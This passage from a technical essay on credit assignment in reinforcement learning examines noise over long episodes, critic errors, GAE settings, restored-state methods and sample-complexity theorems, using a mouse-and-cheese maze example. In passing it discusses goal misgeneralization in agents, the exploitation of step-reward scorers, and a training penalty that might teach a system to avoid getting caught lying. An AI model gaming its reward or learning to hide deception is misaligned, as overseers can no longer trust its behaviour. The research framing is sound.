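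Hilton and colleagues tested the prediction on digit recognition. At each step a network received an image of a handwritten digit, output a label, and immediately got a reward of 1 if the label was correct and 0 if not. The labels had no effect on later steps, so the researchers could lengthen the horizon from 1 to 256 by changing only γ. This made the algorithm credit each label with the rewards for later, unrelated labels. They counted the interactions a network needed to reach 99% accuracy on the training images.

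The number of interactions needed rose roughly linearly with the horizon h. The fit was worse for short horizons and larger networks, and at the shortest horizons the number even fell as h increased, which the researchers thought might be due to poorly chosen training settings. Because the line also has an intercept, from Σ, multiplying a short horizon by ten requires less than ten times as many interactions.

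This supports the view that the training needed grows linearly when the extra actions are irrelevant. In a maze, however, the mouse's position depends on its earlier moves, and it may have to explore before it gets any reward. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that most environments violate the independence assumption, and that the assumption removes the need for exploration.

In the 100-action example, the advantage was always correct for the decisive choice, and the noise came from other actions that changed the same parameter. In this experiment, the multiplier itself is noisy because it includes rewards that the action didn't cause, so giving each action its own parameters doesn't remove the noise.

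### Unrelated rewards between the decision and the outcome

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues built tasks around this difficulty in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018). In one task, the agent had five seconds to pick up a key, for which it got no immediate reward. It then spent 30 seconds in another room collecting apples for points. Finally it reached a locked door, which it could open for 10 points if it had the key. To learn to pick up the key, the agent had to connect that action to a reward that came only after 30 seconds of unrelated rewards.

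They define the signal-to-noise ratio as the squared length of the average gradient divided by the gradient's variance. For the actions in the first phase, with no discount, it is approximately

signal² / (variance of the apple reward × C + variance without the apple phase)

C is the variance of the summed directions u of the first-phase actions, so it tends to grow with the number of those actions. The two kinds of noise multiply because the variation in unrelated reward affects every action in the phase. When the apple reward varies a lot, the ratio is inversely proportional to the variance of that reward. Averaging over more episodes raises the ratio in proportion to the number of episodes.

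As a simplified example, suppose taking the key is a single fifty-fifty choice worth 10 points, so the advantage is +5 for taking it and −5 for leaving it, and the apples are the only source of noise. The signal matches the noise after one episode if the apple reward has a variance of 25, and after about 14 episodes if the variance is 361.

Hung and colleagues tested these two variances and two in between, keeping the average apple reward the same. Agents with a standard recurrent network learned to take the key when the variance was small, and their performance worsened steadily as it increased. In another comparison, each apple was worth 5 points, and the number of apples was either fixed at 36 or random with an average of 36. In both cases, the large apple rewards slowed learning while the agent was still learning to collect them, but the disruption was much greater when the number of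 apples kept varying afterwards. A baseline can subtract even a large reward, but only the part that is predictable.

The mouse's maze has only one reward, so it doesn't have this noise. In a game with many coins and enemies, a disambiguating choice early in the episode could change the total score by a fixed amount, but that effect could still be hard to detect because the rest of the score varies so much.

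### When every step has to succeed

In the 100-action example, one choice always determined the outcome, but in many tasks the outcome also depends on what happens after that choice. If the mouse turns towards the cheese and then gets lost, it receives zero reward, just as it would have if it had gone to the corner.

Motwani and colleagues, who trained a language model on chains of arithmetic problems, analysed this case mathematically. Step j succeeds with probability qⱼ if all the earlier steps did. The model receives a reward of 1 only if the whole chain of H steps succeeds, which has probability s = q₁q₂…q_H. When s is small, the signal-to-noise ratio over N episodes is proportional to N · s. The squared signal shrinks in proportion to s², because a better choice at one step raises the reward only when the rest of the chain succeeds. The variance shrinks only in proportion to s, because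 it comes mainly from the rare successes, each of which still produces a large update.

Their formula gives the following values for the first step of a chain in which every step succeeds 90% of the time:

| Steps in the chain | Whole chain succeeds | Episodes until signal matches noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 7 |
| 10 | 35% | 9 |
| 20 | 12% | 14 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 38,000 |

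The training needed grows slowly with task length at first and then exponentially. Giving the skill at each step its own parameters doesn't prevent this, since the analysis already assumes separate parameters. As tasks get longer, the noise can grow exponentially relative to the signal because the signal fades. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty of long tasks to the variance of the returns that follow a given action, which it argues can grow exponentially with length. That can't be right for a reward between 0 and 1, because its variance never exceeds ¼.

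Real chains can fail even more often than multiplying the success rates of their steps would predict. Before training, the model of Motwani and colleagues solved 83% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35%. Low success rates are also common when language models act as agents. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. Throughout training, fewer than 27% of its attempts fully succeeded. Another 39–47% made real progress but received the same zero reward as complete failures.

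An agent that has misgeneralized its goal may learn more easily than these models, because it is competent by definition. If the mouse can reliably reach whatever it heads for, the steps after the junction barely reduce s. Suppose it turns towards the cheese 5% of the time, always arrives when it does, and never finds the cheese by accident. The formula then gives 17 episodes for the signal to match the noise at the junction. If the mouse gets lost on half of these unfamiliar trips, it needs 37. The length of the walk matters here only because it affects the chance of getting lost.

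Motwani and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, training on gradually longer chains reduces the number of episodes needed per update from exponential in the chain length to linear. Rewarding each correct step has the same effect. Both methods raise the success rate on the early part of the chain before the later part matters. For the mouse, though, rewards for correct steps would have to disambiguate the two goals.

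### Discounting and reliance on the critic

One way to reduce noise is to give less weight to distant rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps after an action counts for about 37% of its value, so much of the irrelevant variation in between disappears from the update, but the relevant reward shrinks too. In the experiment of Hung and colleagues, the apple phase lasted 450 steps. At γ = 0.96, the reward behind the door would keep only about a hundred-millionth of its value when credited to the choice about the key. Such discounting also introduces bias, because the average update no longer points exactly towards a higher total reward, however many episodes go into it.

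A critic offers another way, because its prediction can change at the moment of a decision, long before the reward arrives. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method that gives the paper by Schulman and colleagues its title, makes use of these changes:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

δₜ is any reward at step t plus the change in the critic's prediction over that step. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the later changes count towards the action. At λ = 0, only the immediate change counts. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel one another, and what remains is the full discounted return minus the critic's prediction at step t.

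In the 100-action example without a discount, an accurate critic's prediction stays constant until the decisive choice, then jumps up or down by 1. At λ = 0, the decisive action gets an advantage of +1 or −1 and the other 99 get zero, so there is no noise. At λ = 1, the actions after the decisive one also get zero, because the critic has already predicted the outcome. The actions before it still get +1 or −1, so the critic removes all of the noise if the decisive action comes first and none of it if that action comes last.

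If the critic's prediction doesn't jump at the decisive choice, the policy has to learn from the final reward. Apart from the discount, that reward reaches an action k steps earlier with a weight of λᵏ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives λ = 0.95 as a common default for language models, which leaves 0.6% of the reward after 100 steps. Long responses need a λ extremely close to 1. *Le Critique* (2026) calculates that keeping about 40% of the final signal at the start of a response of 8,192 tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time) requires λ ≈ 0.999888. Several earlier comparisons tested λ = 1 against values so low that the final reward was lost, so they may have missed the useful range.

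Some recent methods set λ = 1 − 1/(cL), where L is the length of the response. The final reward then reaches the first token with a weight of about e^(−1/c) for any L. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) compares this rule with fixed values of λ. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but performance on held-out problems then declined markedly. Setting λ = 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. The length-adjusted rule with c = 0.4, which keeps about 8% of the final reward at the first token, gave the best compromise.

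A critic that has learned mostly from ordinary mazes may go on predicting a high return as the mouse heads for the corner, and, unlike random noise, an error of that kind doesn't average out over more episodes. Wei and colleagues express the difference in an approximate formula for how closely an average over B episodes lines up with the true gradient:

alignment ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here c is the alignment that would remain with unlimited episodes, and ν is the variance divided by the squared average gradient. In the 100-action example without a critic, c = 1 and ν = 99, so the alignment is 0.1 after one episode and 0.71 after 99. A critic can lower ν, but a wrong critic also lowers c, and a larger batch doesn't fix that.

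The researchers tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, comparing PPO, which used a critic, with GRPO, which didn't. The tasks included Pendulum, in which the agent swings a pendulum upright, and HalfCheetah, in which it controls a simulated running robot. They added up each episode's reward and gave it only at the last step. The table shows how many episodes per update GRPO needed to match PPO, for a middle setting of λ and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

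| Actions per episode | Pendulum | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| 25 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Level at 16,384 |
| 200 | Level at 65,536 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |

Longer episodes made the critic far more useful, though how much depended heavily on the task. The critic also received information hidden from the policy, which probably helped PPO. These runs measured general performance, with no proxy goal, and the critic could learn from every episode. If only 1% of episodes are disambiguating, the critic can learn the difference between the goals from about ten episodes in a batch of 1,024.

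### The length of current agent episodes

Zhang's survey, which covers research up to July 2026, gives typical lengths for several language-model tasks. A turn is one complete response from the model, often followed by a result from a tool or a website.

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
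| Household tasks and online shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

The number of episodes needed to learn one choice depends on more than the number of turns, so such a table doesn't show that a choice in a 100-turn episode needs 100 times as many episodes as a single-turn choice. Zhang does at one point estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns. But in a more careful discussion in the survey, Zhang writes that the variance "does not obey a universal horizon-only multiplier". It depends on how the directions of different actions vary together, on the baseline, and on which episodes the agent tends to produce.

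Such a multiplier would be unreliable because it depends on the unit chosen. The same episode might contain 100 turns or 200,000 tokens, and most of those tokens may be nearly certain in advance. Li and colleagues estimate the squared length of uₜ from the model's output probabilities. Averaged over the model's own choices, their estimate equals one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This is 0.5 for a token with two equally likely options, but about 0.02 when one option has a 99% probability and the other 1%. Twenty-five of these predictable tokens therefore add about as much noise as one token with two equally likely options, and a long stretch of predictable text may add very little.

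Li and colleagues designed a baseline that gives more weight to attempts that have accumulated more of this squared length. With groups of 4 attempts, it matched the performance of groups of 32 at the same episode length.

Length still seems to matter in practice. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) compares a method that divides credit among individual actions with one that gives every action in an episode the same credit, again on ALFWorld. Dividing credit raised the success rate by 0.4 percentage points in episodes of up to 5 actions, 1.4 in those of 6 to 10, 3.4 in those of 11 to 20, and 5.6 in those of more than 20. The gain grew partly because longer episodes left more room for improvement, as the simpler method failed in 5.8% of the shortest episodes and 17.4% of the longest. But the gain also rose as a share of those failures, from 7% to 32%. The comparison comes from a single training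 run, and it groups episodes by the number of actions the agent took, which depends partly on how well it performed.

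## How the wrong actions get the credit

In the 100-action example, more episodes averaged out the noise from irrelevant actions. But more episodes don't remove a critic's consistent mistakes, and even random errors can have a lasting effect if training updates on a few episodes before enough have arrived to cancel those errors.

### Coincidences in a few episodes

Take the same 100 two-way choices, each with its own parameter, and suppose the agent has had only five disambiguating outcomes, some successes and some failures. The decisive choice matches all five, because the mouse picked the first option before every success and the second before every failure. The other 99 choices are irrelevant habits, such as which way the mouse goes round a block of wall. If a habit is equally likely to go either way, it matches any one outcome half the time and all five with probability 1/32. The expected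 number of perfect matches is therefore

99 × 1/32 ≈ 3.1

About three irrelevant habits fit the outcomes as well as the decisive choice does, and about three more fit them perfectly in reverse. If a success has an advantage of +1 and a failure −1, the five episodes move the decisive choice's parameter by 5 in total. They also move the parameter of each of these roughly six habits by 5, in one direction or the other.

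Such coincidences quickly become rarer with more outcomes. The expected number of perfect matches in either direction falls from about 6 to 0.2 with ten outcomes, and to 0.05 with twelve. Labeling the decisive action avoids this problem, but it doesn't prevent coincidences among features. For example, five photographs of waterbirds on land might all happen to have an overcast sky.

Ordinary episodes could also reveal that a habit is irrelevant, but only if the mouse sometimes fails in them. Later training doesn't reverse the habit's early reinforcement, because an irrelevant habit has no effect on the reward and its average update is therefore zero from then on. Meanwhile, the signal for the decisive choice keeps growing and eventually far exceeds the coincidental one. The leftover habit is harmless while it stays irrelevant, but it matters if it becomes harmful in deployment, or if the agent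 soon becomes so consistent that it rarely tries the alternatives.

### The critic in CoinRun

A critic learns from the same episodes as the policy, so it can learn the proxy too. If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes, the distance to the corner predicts the reward almost as well as the distance to the cheese does.

In 2022 Langosco and colleagues tested this on their CoinRun agent, which they had trained with the coin always at the end of the level. They compared the critic's predictions on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also measured how strongly each part of an image affected the prediction, and found that the wall at the end of the level had at least as much influence as the coin.

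The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent walked straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's prediction was highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall. The policy's behaviour fitted the goal "move right", while the critic's predictions fitted "get to the wall". They concluded that a policy might learn the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

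The tests show that a critic can predict training rewards well without responding to what earns them. This agent had no disambiguating episodes in training, so it is still unknown whether a few of them would have corrected the critic.

### Prediction errors in one maze

The harm such a critic does depends on where its prediction errors occur. Suppose the mouse reaches a junction on its 11th move. The corner is 21 moves away, and the cheese is 10 moves away in the opposite direction. The discount factor is 0.99, and the critic predicts rewards as though the cheese were in the corner. It predicts 0.82 at the junction and 1 just before the corner.

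If the mouse turns towards the corner, each step raises the prediction by exactly the amount the discount implies, so the prediction error is zero at the junction and all along the corridor. The error is nonzero only when the mouse steps into the empty corner. It is −1 there because the critic predicted a reward of 1 and none arrives.

If the mouse turns towards the cheese, the critic's prediction falls with each step because the mouse gets further from the corner. The error is −0.016 at the junction and +0.25 when the mouse finds the cheese.

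The setting λ in generalized advantage estimation controls how much of these later errors reaches the turn at the junction:

| λ | Advantage of turning to the corner | Advantage of turning to the cheese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.016 | −0.016 |
| 0.95 | −0.29 | +0.03 | +0.33 |
| 1 | −0.82 | +0.10 | +0.91 |

The true difference is 0.91. At λ = 0, training slightly discourages the correct turn and leaves the wrong one alone, and more episodes won't help unless the critic changes. At λ = 0.95, the difference has the right sign but is about a third of its true size. The turn also gets only about 2% of the total blame for going to the corner, spread over the mouse's 31 moves, and each of the 20 moves after the junction gets more than the turn does. Setting λ = 1 restores the full difference but adds more noise from other actions.

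The result is worse if the critic keeps predicting a reward while the mouse waits in the corner. Most of the negative prediction error then comes when time runs out, 97 moves later, so at λ = 0.95 the wrong turn gets an advantage of only −0.05.

The critic does learn from the missing reward. After one such episode it can predict less reward from the position just outside an empty corner, after the next from the position before that, and so on back to the junction. If each update moves the correction back one step, it takes about 20 visits to the same maze to reach the junction. A critic that generalizes between mazes could be quicker, but only if its predictions depend on where the cheese is. If they don't, and 99% of mazes have cheese in the corner, it will settle on a prediction of 0.99 just before the corner. Each ordinary maze then produces an error of +0.01 and each disambiguating maze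 an error of −0.99, so the errors average to zero over all mazes.

### Ambiguous rewards and bad credit

Steven Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026) lists ambiguous rewards and bad credit assignment as separate obstacles to giving an AI system the intended goal, so more disambiguating episodes would not necessarily be enough. The essay concerns a hypothetical system with a learned value function, which acts as a critic and also determines which plans appeal to the system.

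Rewards are ambiguous when several value functions fit the whole reward history but disagree about new situations. Byrnes's example is a penalty for lying, which might equally be a penalty for getting caught. Bad credit assignment happens when the system misidentifies what caused a reward. If an identical twin punches someone who mistakes her for her sister, the victim may become nervous around the sister, even though the punch itself was unambiguous.

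The two obstacles overlap, since Byrnes gives ambiguity as one reason credit is misassigned. Another reason is that credit can go only to concepts the system already has, and early in training it may have none that corresponds to the true cause. A mouse whose network doesn't yet represent the cheese can't credit the cheese, even in a maze that fully separates the two goals.

Byrnes's argument is conceptual, without experiments, and the value function in the essay influences behaviour more directly than a PPO critic does. The distinction still applies to the maze. Moving the cheese removes the ambiguity in the reward, but the worked example shows that the update can still credit the wrong moves.

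### When the record can't settle the matter

Zhang proves that in some cases no method can work out the credit from a log of the text, the action and the outcome. It can even be impossible to tell whether the credit is positive or negative.

For example, an agent presses button A if a coin lands heads and button B if it lands tails, but the log doesn't record the coin flip. Every episode earns a reward of 1. The table gives two possible worlds that would both produce this log.

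| | Heads (agent presses A) | Tails (agent presses B) | Average effect of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | B would have earned 0 | A would also have earned 1 | +½ |
| World 2 | B would also have earned 1 | A would have earned 0 | −½ |

Button A is better on average in the first world and worse in the second. Both worlds produce identical logs, so a larger log wouldn't help tell them apart.

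The proof depends on a hidden fact that influences the agent's choice. An ordinary policy gradient avoids this problem when the agent samples its action from probabilities that depend only on its recorded input, because the randomness then works like a controlled experiment. The result is more worrying for methods that assign credit by reading transcripts, especially if the transcript leaves out a screen image, a memory or the state of a website.

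Zhang also proves that if we restore the exact situation before an action, try both that action and an alternative, and let the same policy continue under the same conditions, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect. But feeding a language model the earlier text again doesn't necessarily recreate its internal state, and it doesn't undo changes to an outside program. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much they differ.

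### Correct steps in failed answers

Researchers can measure how often blame falls on the wrong steps in language models, because a judge can inspect the many steps in a long answer. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected 66,208 answers to mathematics problems from a 14-billion-parameter model. The 14,896 failed answers contained about 118 million tokens. The researchers divided these failed answers into steps and judged them with both a general language model and a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps.

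| Judge | Tokens in correct steps | Share of all tokens in failed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 38 million | 32% |
| General language model | 65 million | 55% |
| Both judges agree | 26 million | 22% |

The model was asked to add the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. It made an arithmetic mistake, then found the correct sum of 2,107 by adding the numbers one at a time, but went back to its earlier mistake and answered 2,093. Penalizing the whole failed answer also penalizes the check that found the correct sum.

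A correct step doesn't necessarily make success more likely, though. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ForkGRPO* on grade-school mathematics, using a diffusion language model, which produces text by filling in masked positions. They stopped an answer at several points, had the model finish it eight times from each, and used the success rate to estimate the chance of success from there. Over the first ten training steps, 8% to 38% of the segments in failed answers had raised the chance of success, and 1% to 5% of the segments in successful answers had lowered it.

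Some of these changes are probably estimation errors. Jia and colleagues compared estimates from smaller samples of continuations with estimates from 32. The direction of the change agreed 92.3% of the time with eight continuations and 74.4% with two. The true error rates are probably somewhat higher, because the smaller samples were drawn from the same 32 continuations.

There is less evidence for agents that use tools and websites. *STEP* (2025) presents cases from computer and phone tasks in which a failed attempt matched a successful one until a single wrong action, but does not report how common such cases are. *TAPO* (2026) defines a similar error for search agents and describes it as a bias in GRPO. When an episode fails, a useful tool call gets the same penalty as a useless one.

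That is too strong as a general description, because with fresh episodes such errors cancel out on average. The figures from Yang and colleagues and from Jia and colleagues therefore measure how much credit is misplaced within single answers, but they don't show that training converges on the wrong behaviour.

Some of the damage seems to last. Yang and colleagues halved the penalty on steps that both judges considered correct, and average accuracy on two sets of competition problems rose from 61.25% to 63.30%. They trained for eight passes over a fixed collection of answers, so errors in that collection couldn't cancel against errors in new answers. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that GRPO training sometimes made correct answers less likely, or barely more likely. The gains were smallest on questions where the wrong answers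 were partly right.

*Gradient Coupling* (2025) examines a related puzzle in agents that pointlessly repeat the same action. These repetitions occur more often in failed episodes than in successful ones, so training should discourage them on average. Yet the agents became more consistent in some repetitions. Shared parameters could explain this, since an update that strengthens a useful action can also strengthen a useless one that resembles it.

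### Restoring a state and trying again

The most direct remedy is the comparison in Zhang's proof. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models by replacing PPO's critic. At each step of an answer, the model writes nine continuations from that point, and their average reward serves as the predicted value. A step's credit is the value after it minus the value before it.

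The critic looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in returns. But when it had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. A critic can explain much of the variance by recognizing which problems are hard, but to assign credit it must distinguish between steps in the same problem. A critic that has learned to predict the distance to the corner would also score well on the usual measure and choose poorly between steps.

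VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO on both mathematics datasets and with both models tested. On the harder dataset, it matched PPO's best result in 9 times fewer updates with the smaller model and 2.8 times fewer with the larger one. Each update took longer, but VinePPO still reached that result 3.0 times faster with the smaller model and 1.5 times faster with the larger one. When the two methods had the same accuracy on training problems, VinePPO did better on new ones.

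In the maze, this method would credit only the correct turn. Suppose again that the mouse turns towards the cheese 5% of the time and that this turn alone decides the outcome. Without a discount, the value is 0.05 at the junction and 1 after the correct turn, so the turn gets a credit of 0.95 and the remaining moves get none.

The method is less useful when the mouse goes to the corner. In 63% of cases, all nine continuations from the junction also head for the corner. The estimated value at the junction is then 0, the same as after the wrong turn, so the policy learns nothing from the episode. VinePPO also uses the continuations only to estimate values, so if one of them finds the cheese, the policy doesn't train on that success.

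ForkGRPO does train on its continuations, and it outperformed the method it extends by an average of 0.75 percentage points across four benchmarks. But it starts them where the model is most uncertain, and a mouse that prefers the corner is not very uncertain at the junction. ForkGRPO measures uncertainty by entropy, and a 5% to 95% split has less than a third of the entropy of an even split. The method might therefore start its continuations at a place where the mouse hesitates for some unimportant reason.

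There can also be too few continuations to estimate credit reliably. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (Teng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) estimated a value for every token from eight continuations and compared these values within groups, as GRPO does. Early tokens often got credit with the wrong sign, and the results were consistently worse than with a single reward for the whole answer. One early token barely changes the chance of success, but if that chance is around 50%, the difference between two estimates, each from eight continuations, has a typical error of 25 percentage points. Reducing the error to 5 points would take 200 continuations per estimate.

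VinePPO probably avoided this because it valued whole steps and didn't rescale the credit within groups. Teng and colleagues estimated the value at just one intermediate point in each answer. Their method averaged 42.5% across eight benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 40.9% for the best alternative. A choice between the cheese and the corner is an easier case because it changes the chance of a reward from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

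### Credit for turns and shared states

Restoring a state is harder when an agent has sent an email or changed a database. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) describes GiGPO, a method that draws its comparisons from episodes the agent has already completed. It groups all the steps that start from the same state and compares the discounted final rewards that followed. If several mice pass through the same junction, GiGPO compares the turns they took there.

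The steps after the turn still affect the comparison. *AdaStep* (2026) describes two attempts at an online shopping task in which the agent chose the correct pack size. In one, it bought the item straight away and finished in 8 steps. In the other, it returned to the search results, looked through more pages and finished in 23. The comparison gave the correct choice negative credit in the longer attempt. AdaStep's method adjusts how much weight it gives such comparisons, and it gave the choice positive credit in both attempts.

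*Back to the Definition* (2026) links the states from all attempts into a graph and calculates each state's value from every route that passes through it. It proves that the error in the credit disappears as these values become accurate. This guarantee helps little with a rare choice, because if all eight attempts go to the corner, the graph contains no route to the cheese.

A critic can also predict values for whole turns, so information has to pass through fewer steps. *VETTA* (2026) trains one critic to predict values for both complete responses and the tokens within them, and reports better agent performance. A turn-level critic can still learn the proxy, as the CoinRun critic did.

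These experiments measured whether models completed tasks, or how quickly they learned to. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) observes that most evaluation of such agents still focuses on final success. Teng and colleagues also had a separate model continue from intermediate points in correct answers, and found that their method had produced better intermediate steps. But better steps towards an answer don't show which goal a model would pursue if two goals required different actions. VinePPO's better results on new problems don't show this either, because those problems came from the same datasets as the training problems. To measure the learned goal, researchers would have to train agents with and without the remedy on the same few disambiguating episodes, then test them where the goals conflict, such as in a maze where the cheese has been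 moved.

### How a reward for steps becomes a new proxy

Process supervision scores each step directly, so the agent no longer has to wait for the final outcome. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) adds rewards at the end of individual turns, for example. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method that combines the scores from a process reward model with the final result:

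reward = w × (average step score) + (1 − w) × (final correctness)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the step scores count. This can help if the scores reflect progress towards the true goal. But a scorer trained mostly on ordinary mazes might favour steps towards the corner. Suppose it gives the walk to the corner an average score of 0.9 and the walk to the cheese 0.3. With w = 0.5, the total reward is 0.45 for the corner and 0.65 for the cheese, so the reward difference Δ shrinks from 1 to 0.2. Once w exceeds 0.625, the corner gets the higher reward, and more episodes only strengthen the mouse's tendency to go there.

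Credit from restored states doesn't have this weakness. When we add up the changes in value over an episode, the intermediate values cancel and leave the final reward minus the value at the start, so a mouse can't increase the total by taking steps that merely look good. Scores from a learned judge don't have to add up this way, and the judges that Yang and colleagues used disagreed widely about which steps were correct.

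Partial credit can also reward failure when a method compares attempts. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that GRPO reinforces any attempt that beats its group's average, even a wrong one. If most attempts score −1 and the average is −0.9, a wrong answer that scores −0.5 gets positive credit. Similarly, if eight mice all miss the cheese, GRPO could still reinforce one of them, perhaps the one that walked most efficiently to the corner.

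There is little direct evidence that step rewards create new goals. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used only outcome rewards. It also mentions that process reward models are known to fail when step scores are exploited, but gives no measurements.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests that an intermediate step can easily become a goal. Their agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected keys it had no use for before opening the remaining chests. The researchers suggested that it had learned to value keys partly because they were less sparse than the reward. A designer who added a small reward for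 each key to speed up learning would directly reinforce key collecting as a goal.

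## What mathematical results say about long episodes

A designer may prefer a single reward at the end, even though learning is slower, because step rewards can create a new proxy. Some of the delay comes from the training method, such as a critic that has learned the wrong thing. Several theorems address the part that no method could avoid. They concern whether a learner that gets one final reward after H steps needs many more episodes than it would with shorter episodes, or with a reward at every step.

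Most of these theorems bound the number of episodes needed to find a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. An upper bound shows that a given number is enough for some learner, while a lower bound shows that every learner needs at least a given number on the hardest task of some kind. The scale of returns matters because an error of 1 is total failure if returns run from 0 to 1 but small if they run from 0 to 100. Returns here run from 0 to 1 unless stated otherwise.

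### Long episodes with few distinct situations

In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes must grow at least in proportion to H, as it did for every method then known. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved them wrong for tasks with a limited number of states S and actions A. Leaving out constants and some smaller logarithms, their method needs at most

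S⁵A⁴ · (log H)³ / ε³

episodes. With 100 states and ε = 0.1, lengthening the episode from 100 steps to 10,000 raises their full bound less than sixfold.

The method builds a list of candidate policies by rounding the transition probabilities and rewards of every possible task to a fine grid and taking the best policy for each rounded task. The list is enormous, but the number of episodes needed to compare the policies grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, and so with log H. To avoid running every candidate, the method stores the result each time the agent takes an action in a state, and tests new policies by stringing these results into simulated episodes. It runs the real task only when it would probably run out of stored results.

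This works because a state responds the same way whenever the agent reaches it, so one long episode can be used to simulate many others. A single maze with a fixed layout meets that condition. Its reward can also be sparse, because the theorem limits only the total reward, which can all come on the last step. But the bound on the number of episodes is too large to be useful even here. For 100 open cells, four moves and ε = 0.1, it exceeds 10¹⁵, even if the omitted constant is 1. Each new layout also adds a new set of states, and a language model's state is the whole text so far, which almost never recurs.

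### Working out step rewards from totals

The learner in that theorem sees each reward when it earns it. It has a harder task if several steps earn something and it sees only the total. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied this problem for a learner with a fixed collection of past episodes. Their method uses half of the episodes to fit a function that assigns a reward to each action in each state, so that the sums match the recorded totals. It then labels the other half with these fitted rewards and passes them to any algorithm that requires step rewards. Compared with what that algorithm would achieve with true step rewards, the extra error is at most of order

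H^(3/2) · √(C · log K / n)

Here n is the number of episodes and K is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often a policy the algorithm might choose takes that action in that state to how often the data contain it. Keeping the extra error below ε therefore takes about H³ · C · log K / ε² episodes, which is polynomial in H rather than exponential.

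The theorem requires only the ratio at each step to be small, not the ratio for the whole episode, even though each total belongs to a whole episode. Suppose the data take the right branch 90% of the time at each of 100 junctions, and the best policy always takes it. The ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, at any one junction, but 1/0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000, for the complete sequence of 100 right turns. However, if the state contains the whole history, as it does for a language model, an action in the last state identifies the entire episode. The ratio at the last step then equals the ratio for the whole episode, so C can grow exponentially with length.

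Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove that any policy's advantage function can serve as the step reward without changing which policy is best. Using the policy's Q-function (its expected returns) instead can lead to a worse policy.

An agent that gathers its own episodes must also decide what to try. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the number of episodes such an agent needs. The bound grows as H³/ε², about one factor of H more than a comparable method needs with step rewards. It also grows with the task's coverability, which is the coverage ratio that the best possible single dataset would achieve against all policies under consideration.

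Their algorithm fits the step rewards and the expected returns together, and favours optimistic combinations so that the agent tries routes that might turn out well. They show that fitting the rewards first and planning afterwards, which seems simpler, can keep the agent from ever finding a good policy, because a wrong estimate can send it to places where nothing it observes will correct the estimate.

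### The price of seeing only the total

These upper bounds leave open whether the extra factor of H is necessary or comes from loose proofs. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) mostly answers this for fixed data. In its setting, each step can earn up to 1, so returns run from 0 to H. The paper proves that a learner that sees only a noisy total reward for each episode needs on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes in the worst case, and that its algorithm needs no more than that, apart from coverage and logarithmic factors. An earlier lower bound for learners that see the reward at each step is H³/ε². If returns are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an error of ε corresponds to Hε on the original scale, so the two bounds become H²/ε² and H/ε².

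The hard case behind the lower bound has H two-way choices, each with a slightly better option, and no choice affects what comes later. The final label is either full marks or nothing, drawn at random with a probability that depends on the choices. If making every choice well instead of badly raises the chance of full marks by Δ, each choice contributes Δ/H, and detecting a difference that small takes on the order of (H/Δ)² episodes. A learner that gets a sizeable fraction of the choices wrong loses an amount comparable to Δ, so replacing Δ with ε gives a lower bound on the order of H²/ε² episodes.

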